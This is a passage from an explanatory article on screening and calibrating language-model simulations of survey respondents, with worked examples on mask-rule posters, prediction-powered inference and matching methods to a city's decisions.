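| Screening method | Posters selected | Selected posters that work | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Model that selects 81% of good posters and 83% of useless ones | 83 | 8 | 10% |
| Model that selects 80% of good posters and 30% of useless ones | 35 | 8 | 23% |

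The second row uses the highest rates that Cui and colleagues found, at which the screen is no better than choosing posters at random. The third row is invented, but a model that good would let the city test 35 posters instead of 100 and still find eight of the ten that work.

Small effects are the hardest to screen for, and most effects in social science are fairly small. Hullman and colleagues mention simulations by Manning and colleagues that correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 causal links, and both mistakes involved smaller effects.

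Lee objects to this use as well, comparing it to interviewing a parrot to find out about its owner, which is pointless if you have to talk to the owner anyway. But screening can reduce the number of human studies if the model is better than chance at picking effective posters. The city can check this after a few rounds by also testing a random sample of the rejected posters. Otherwise it would never learn which good ones the model had rejected.

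### Correcting simulations with a fresh human sample

Correcting a model's predictions with a survey of real people, as Wei and Zhu did, is called *statistical calibration*. One common version, *prediction-powered inference*, also lets the researcher choose how much weight (*λ*) the predictions get. It estimates an average as

human average − *λ* × (average prediction for the people surveyed − average prediction for everyone).

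Suppose 70% of 300 surveyed residents wear masks. The model predicts 50% for those 300 and 52% for the whole city. Both predictions are far too low, but the shared error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the survey included, by chance, slightly too many people who don't wear masks. If *λ* is 1, the corrected estimate is 72%. The researcher chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the predictions are useless, *λ* will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the survey average.

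This method gives valid confidence intervals in large samples even if the model is badly biased, which passing the earlier tests does not guarantee. It requires that the people surveyed represent the population and that the researcher did not use their answers to train the model.

So far the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined estimates were at most as precise as estimates from 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%. Another team gained up to 14% on two large surveys.

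For a simple average, the arithmetic shows why. With *n* human answers, *N* predictions for other people and a correlation of *r* between predictions and answers, the best choice of *λ* gives the precision of

*n* / (1 − *r*² × *N* / (*n* + *N*))

human answers. A 13% gain with these sample sizes corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35. To be worth twice as many people, the predictions would need a correlation of about 0.74, much higher than the links between predicted and actual individual differences that Ahn and colleagues found.

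Lee asks why anyone with human data would need the model. That is a fair point for a small survey on a simple question, and Hullman and colleagues raise it too. A 13% gain matters more when each answer is expensive to collect, as in a medical trial.

Calibration also can't replace the missing data on an untried law. The city can use a December survey to correct the model's errors about that month, when masks were voluntary, but to correct its errors about a compulsory rule, the city needs answers from people who live under one.

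### Matching the method to the decision

| What the city has | Decision it can support |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot and few-shot passes in December | Estimating the answers of other residents in December |
| Accurate transfer across many similar rule changes | A provisional forecast for another such change, such as how many masks to order |
| Simulations of many possible posters | Which posters to test on people |
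| Simulations and a fresh survey under the new rule | Whether the rule is working well enough to keep |
| Only simulations of a law nobody has tried | Which reactions to prepare for and look out for |

The city can move from the last row to the one above it by running a pilot. It could make masks compulsory in 20 buildings chosen at random, survey the residents, and use their answers to correct the model's predictions for the other buildings. The simulations would also help the city design the survey. If some simulated residents start taking the stairs to avoid wearing a mask in the lift, the city should ask real residents whether they do the same.
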